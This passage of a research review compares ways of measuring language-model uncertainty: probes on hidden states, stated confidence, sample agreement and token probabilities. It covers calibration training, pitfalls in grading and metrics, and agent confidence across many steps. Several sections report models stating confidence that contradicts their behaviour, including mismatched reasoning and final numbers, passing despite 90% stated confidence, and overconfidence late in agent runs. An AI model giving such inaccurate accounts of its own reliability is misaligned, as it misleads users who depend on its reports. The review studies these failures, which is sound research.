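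| Right-or-wrong labels (ConfTuner) | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

On unfamiliar questions, a model trained on the probe's scores had about half the ECE of one trained on either alternative. This is surprising because observed accuracy was the better estimate of how often the model gets a question right. With ten samples per question, its typical error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score.

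To find out why the probe's targets worked better, the researchers mixed the two kinds of target. When they ranked the training examples by observed accuracy but used the probe's range of values, ECE on unfamiliar sets was 0.233. When they ranked the examples by the probe but used the values from observed accuracy, it was 0.145. So most of the probe's advantage comes from how it ranks the examples. The gain came mainly from questions that the models almost never answered correctly.

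Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn than observed accuracy. The probe computes them from the model's own hidden states, so a model trained on them can compute something similar for a new question. Observed accuracy also depends on things that the hidden states don't reflect, which the model can only memorise question by question. In support of this, models trained on the probe's order reproduced their own training targets more closely. The researchers say this explanation is consistent with their results but not proved.

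ConfTuner trains models to state their confidence without using a probe's scores as targets, so it doesn't need access to hidden states. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was slightly higher than that of the probe-trained models, but its AUROC and Brier score were better. However, it trains only the final number, which can conflict with the reasoning. When its responses also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points 28% of the time. One response gave its confidence as "maybe around 60%" in the reasoning and then 20 as the final number. Such conflicts were very rare (0.1%) in models trained on the probe's scores.

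### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli (2026) preregistered a similar experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, so the target was another version of observed accuracy. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right.

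Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 on 1,000 new questions, and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter caused the failure by removing 893 questions, including nearly all those with a low target. The target was almost always 95% in the remaining training set, so the model could fit the data by writing 95% for every question.

Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for an entropy score computed from token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the match between targets and questions. Accuracy was still about 7.5 percentage points below the original model's.

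Even the rescued version was not calibrated. It stated 95% confidence on 498 questions and 5% on 494, probably because the model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% confidence and 22.3% at 5%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Anyone with some labelled answers could correct the two stated confidences to 77% and 22%. The result comes from one small model and one training run. Its main general lesson is that a model has to see examples of low confidence to learn when to state it, even though those examples contain wrong answers.

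### Does the calibration carry over to new tasks?

There is better evidence that trained calibration carries over to new questions of a familiar kind than to unfamiliar kinds. The models that Xi and colleagues trained on probe scores stayed fairly well calibrated when they moved from TriviaQA to other factual questions. SimpleQA was still difficult, and with the question-level targets the Brier score there was 0.101, worse than the 0.071 the model would have scored by always stating its average accuracy of 7.7% as its confidence.

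On MATH-500, the model trained on trivia had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872. The probe that supplied its training targets had an ECE of 0.398 on the same problems, so the model's probabilities transferred far better than the probe's. But the model got 90% of the problems right, so it would have had a low ECE if it had usually stated about 90% confidence. The AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because the same model fine-tuned without the probe's scores had an AUROC of only 0.718.

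Cacioli's rescued model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where its AUROC was 0.616. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but training also changed its answer format, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better answers. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions. These experiments give no reason to assume that a developer's calibration on exam questions will hold for contract law.

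Training also leaves models overconfident in errors they make consistently. Xi and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions with reordered options. On questions where it mostly chose the same wrong option, its confidence still averaged 69%, though only 6% of its answers were right.

### Can an outsider check it?

A user who reads "80% sure" can't tell from the text whether the developer trained the model to state calibrated confidence, but can run some checks without an answer key. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences that a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. A user can ask the question repeatedly, average the confidence for each distinct answer and add up the averages. When Xi and colleagues did this for TriviaQA, the original Qwen3-14B's total averaged 229%, and training on the probe's scores lowered it to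 138%. Damani and colleagues found that totals from the RLCR-trained model clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

This check measures coherence, and a model can be coherent without being calibrated. For example, a model passes if it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia with 100% confidence. A model can also fail the check and still be calibrated in the usual sense. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, giving the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer 10% of the time, always with 90% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence levels for the two answers add up to 180%.

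Checking calibration requires labelled questions, but not many. With 100 answers given with 80% confidence, the observed accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points, small enough to reveal the calibration errors of 20 or 30 points that are common in models not trained for calibration. But the questions have to resemble those the user will ask, and the user has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

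A user with those labels could also recalibrate the model's stated confidence. The developer's training then helps that user mainly if it improves discrimination, which recalibration can't do, or keeps the stated confidence accurate when the questions change. A user without labels depends more on the training and can't check whether it worked.

### Why both sides can claim these results

Defenders of black-box methods can point out that the finished model states its confidence as text in one reply. RLCR and ConfTuner also train the model to do this using only answer keys, without a probe. On new datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was better than both a probe and an outside predictor trained on the same kind of labels.

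Defenders of internal access can reply that the training required the weights, and that the best of the targets Xi and colleagues compared within one procedure came from hidden states. The probe remained better calibrated on the unfamiliar factual sets, with an average ECE of 0.056 against 0.099 for the best model trained on its scores. Guo and colleagues also found that confidence training changed the model's output mainly at the confidence number and left the structure of its hidden states almost unchanged. They conclude that the model already had an internal signal of its reliability and that training improved how it expressed it.

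The two accounts are compatible, because one describes what the user needs and the other what the developer needs. The difference matters when a closed model's stated confidence is poorly calibrated, because its customers can't apply RLCR or Xi and colleagues' method to it and have to fall back on repeated sampling, recalibration or an outside predictor.

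## Why direct comparisons reach different answers

To find out how much customers lose by seeing only text, researchers can score the same answers with methods that need different levels of access. Several studies have done this, but their results differ on which methods work best. Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers marked the answers, worded their prompts and measured success.

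### Token probabilities against agreement between answers

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered every question once, then 15 more times for the methods that measure agreement between answers. Bouchard and Chauhan compared these methods with token probabilities. They call token probabilities white-box, although using them requires only grey-box access. They did not test hidden states.

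For each method, they used labelled answers to choose a threshold and accepted the answers that scored above it. If $P$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and $R$ is the share of right answers that the method accepts, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Dataset | Best of six agreement scores | Best of two token-probability scores | Best language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
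| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Agreement did better than token probabilities on all six datasets, by between 0.01 and 0.07. But the table compares the best of six agreement scores with the best of only two token-probability scores, so agreement had more chances to do well. Agreement also required 15 extra answers per question, while token probabilities come with the first answer.

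F1 can also make a weak method look good when the model is usually right. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so accepting every answer would have given $P = 0.7$, $R = 1$ and an F1 of 0.82. The token-probability method's F1 of 0.86 is only slightly better.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested more methods on two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Their seven datasets include translation and summarisation as well as question answering. They discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio is the improvement over random discarding, divided by the improvement a perfect ordering would give, so 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

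| Length of answer (characters) | Sequence probability (grey-box) | Semantic entropy (grey-box) | Deg (black-box) | Distance between hidden states (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
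| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.14 |

Sequence probability did best of these four on answers of up to six characters, and Deg, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, did best on longer ones. Sequence probability's lead makes sense for one-letter answers, because repeated sampling only estimates a probability that a grey-box user can read directly. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a weaker sign of how sure the model is of the meaning. But the shortest answers probably come mostly from a multiple-choice exam, and the longest from summaries, translations and worked solutions, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the task.

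The method in the last column performed poorly. It measures how far a hidden state lies from those of training examples. Unlike a probe, it doesn't learn from right-or-wrong labels, so its poor results are only weak evidence about the probes that did well in other studies.

The benchmark also includes biographies, which it checks claim by claim. Vashurin and colleagues did not use sampling methods there, because a second biography might not mention the claim in question. All six methods they tested used token probabilities. The best, claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the model's alternatives to each token would change the claim's meaning. Its AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.74 across five combinations of model and language. These results do not show whether a black-box method would have done better or worse.

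### Ranking or calibration

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten samples. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions, and recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set. The table covers the 842 test questions for which they had all three signals. "Separation" is the term in the Brier score that rewards discrimination.

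| Signal | ECE | Separation | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The order by ECE is the reverse of the order by Brier score. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50% after recalibration. Agreement was less well calibrated, but it had a better Brier score because its separation was twice as large.

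The probe's second place is weak evidence about how well hidden states can predict correctness. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the hidden state before the model began to answer, to predict whether the ten samples would disagree more than usual rather than whether an answer was correct. Measuring the samples' agreement therefore did better than predicting it, but took about ten times as much compute.

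*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) gives a more extreme example of conflicting metrics. Ha and Vo trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and tested them on RACE, a reading comprehension dataset. A probe trained on other RACE questions had an AUROC of 0.746 and an ECE of 0.081. A probe trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, had an AUROC of only 0.520 but an ECE of 0.014.

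The nearly useless probe has by far the best ECE. Its two scores are compatible only if it assigned almost every answer about the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy.

### How researchers mark the answers

Most studies grade answers automatically. A common method, ROUGE-L, compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score.

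If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29. A researcher using the common threshold of 0.5 would mark this correct answer wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, so sequence probability appears to have detected an error, when both it and the marking method have only penalised length.

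Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four open models and four datasets. They graded the same answers in seven ways, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grading. The rankings of sequence probability, length-adjusted token probability and probes varied the most. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, was competitive when grading was based on shared words or overall similarity, but came last when a language model graded the answers.

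Four people checked each of 450 answers to test which grading methods to trust. Language-model judges agreed best with the people and were much less sensitive to length.

Santilli and colleagues also prove that random marking errors are less harmful than errors related to the uncertainty score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are independent of the score once one knows whether an answer is right, their result simplifies to

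$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the methods stay in the same order as long as $a + b$ is more than 1. If the errors depend on something that also affects the score, such as length, they favour some methods over others, and a larger test set doesn't fix this.

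A marker and an uncertainty method may share biases other than length. When Vashurin and colleagues marked translations with COMET, a metric designed for translation, no method clearly won. When they used AlignScore, a language model that checks whether two texts agree, black-box methods that use an entailment model to compare sampled answers clearly won. AlignScore's training data also includes entailment tasks, so it may make some of the same mistakes as these methods. The results by answer length also rely on AlignScore, so shared mistakes may explain part of Deg's lead on longer answers. Vashurin and colleagues did not test this.

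Language-model judges can create a similar problem. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes could inflate the score's measured performance.

### How the prompt asks for confidence

Studies that compare a probe with stated confidence usually test one way of asking for it. Ghosh and colleagues tried three: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the third, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

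If the three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the answers similarly. Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. They found correlations of 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision.

The models' decisions also contradict their stated confidence more directly. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever $p$ is above 2/3. A model that was really 90% sure should always answer, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

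The correlations are low partly because the stated numbers varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher. The models were also small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Even so, a result for one way of asking may not hold for another.

### Questions unlike the ones used for fitting

A probe's results also depend on how closely the test questions resemble its training examples. Campos and colleagues tested this on two open models that gave one-word verdicts on whether their own programs were correct. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for predicting whether the verdict was right. "Output" is the probability the model assigned to its verdict. This score requires grey-box access but no training labels. "Causal probe" is a probe that uses only a small part of the hidden state.

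| Test | Qwen3-Coder: output | Qwen3-Coder: probe | Qwen3-Coder: causal probe | gpt-oss: output | gpt-oss: probe | gpt-oss: causal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.713 |
| New programming language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.646 |
| Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.599 |
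| Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.476 | 0.605 |

The ordinary probe beat the output probability by 0.12 and 0.23 when the programming language was familiar. With a new language, its lead fell to 0.03 and 0.13. With a new benchmark, it lost all four comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.15, and was no better than guessing. Switching benchmarks is a larger change than translating the same puzzles into another language, because LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries.

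The causal probe is an attempt to find a signal that survives such changes:

1. The researchers take two programs that the model has judged correctly.
2. While the model judges the first program, they replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from the second.
3. They adjust which part they replace until the swap makes the model give the second program's verdict.
4. They train a probe on this part alone, which consists of six numbers.

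For Qwen3-Coder, the causal probe was the most robust method when the language changed, beating the best method without swaps by an average of 0.042. Probes on six randomly chosen directions did much worse, so using fewer numbers does not by itself explain the advantage. For gpt-oss, the causal probe did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the language changed. On new benchmarks, no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably for either model. Results can therefore depend as much on how a researcher reads the hidden states as on having access to them.

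### Open models and closed models

Ou and colleagues note that white-box methods are less applicable to models available only through an API. Much of the evidence for internal signals therefore comes from small and medium-sized open models, while outsiders studying the strongest closed models rely on the models' outputs.

The same split appears within single studies. Bouchard and Chauhan tested both GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but they could compare the two kinds of score only on Gemini because they had no access to GPT-3.5's token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues tested only black-box methods on GPT-4o-mini. Ghosh and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger of the two models that Campos and colleagues probed has 30 billion. Hayes and colleagues tested their outside predictor on models as strong as GPT-6 Astra but could not compare it with a probe on the same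 models.

This matters partly because methods improve by different amounts as models become more capable. Vashurin and colleagues found that P(True) was mostly no better than random on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They suggest that these models may be too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, most ways of asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence beat the other black-box methods. For the two smaller models, many of those ways did only about as well as agreement.

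Agreement, unlike stated confidence, may become less reliable as models get larger. Tan and colleagues found that in larger models, a greater share of errors are ones the model repeats every time, which agreement can't detect. A comparison on small open models could therefore underrate stated confidence and overrate agreement for someone who uses a flagship model. Only the developers of such a model can measure whether a probe's lead would grow or shrink on it.

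Researchers can reduce the mismatch by running black-box methods on the largest open models they can probe. For closed models, only the developer can make the full comparison or give outsiders the access to make it.

### Confidence over many steps

Most of these comparisons concern a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that work on a task over many steps and see the result of each action before choosing the next. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

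One study ran two models on HotpotQA, where the agent searches for information and has at most six steps. It ran two others on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The study compared the models' stated confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone, fitted to the outcomes of other runs. Apart from those outcomes, the baseline uses only information that a black-box user has. None of the methods tested used token probabilities or hidden states, so the results do not show whether internal signals would do better.

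In the table, the gap is average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Lin and colleagues do not report every figure for Gemini.

| Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
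| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | — | — | 0.495 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step number. For Qwen2.5-32B, it ranked the runs slightly better but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically reliable after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. For Gemini, stated confidence ranked the runs better but was much worse calibrated. The step number was useless for ranking Gemini's runs because most were short and similar in length.

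On ALFWorld, the step number scored best on both metrics. Successful runs tend to finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's stated confidence was misleading because it tended to be higher in failed runs.

The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. When Lin and colleagues gave the HotpotQA baseline the total number of steps in each run, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, above the AUROC of Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence. But nobody knows the total until the run ends, and it partly reveals the outcome.

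All four models were overconfident late in their runs, and averaging over steps can hide this. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's average confidence was 17 percentage points below its success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Using isotonic regression to recalibrate all the steps together reduced the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini's late gap is less certain, because it comes from only 13 steps, and Gemini was not run on the longer ALFWorld test.

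Late overconfidence is a practical problem because a warning is useful only while the agent can still recover. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models' stated confidence in their action averaged about 85%. The agents later undid the damage in about 60% of these runs, but at most 10% succeeded, because by then the agents had used too many of their steps.
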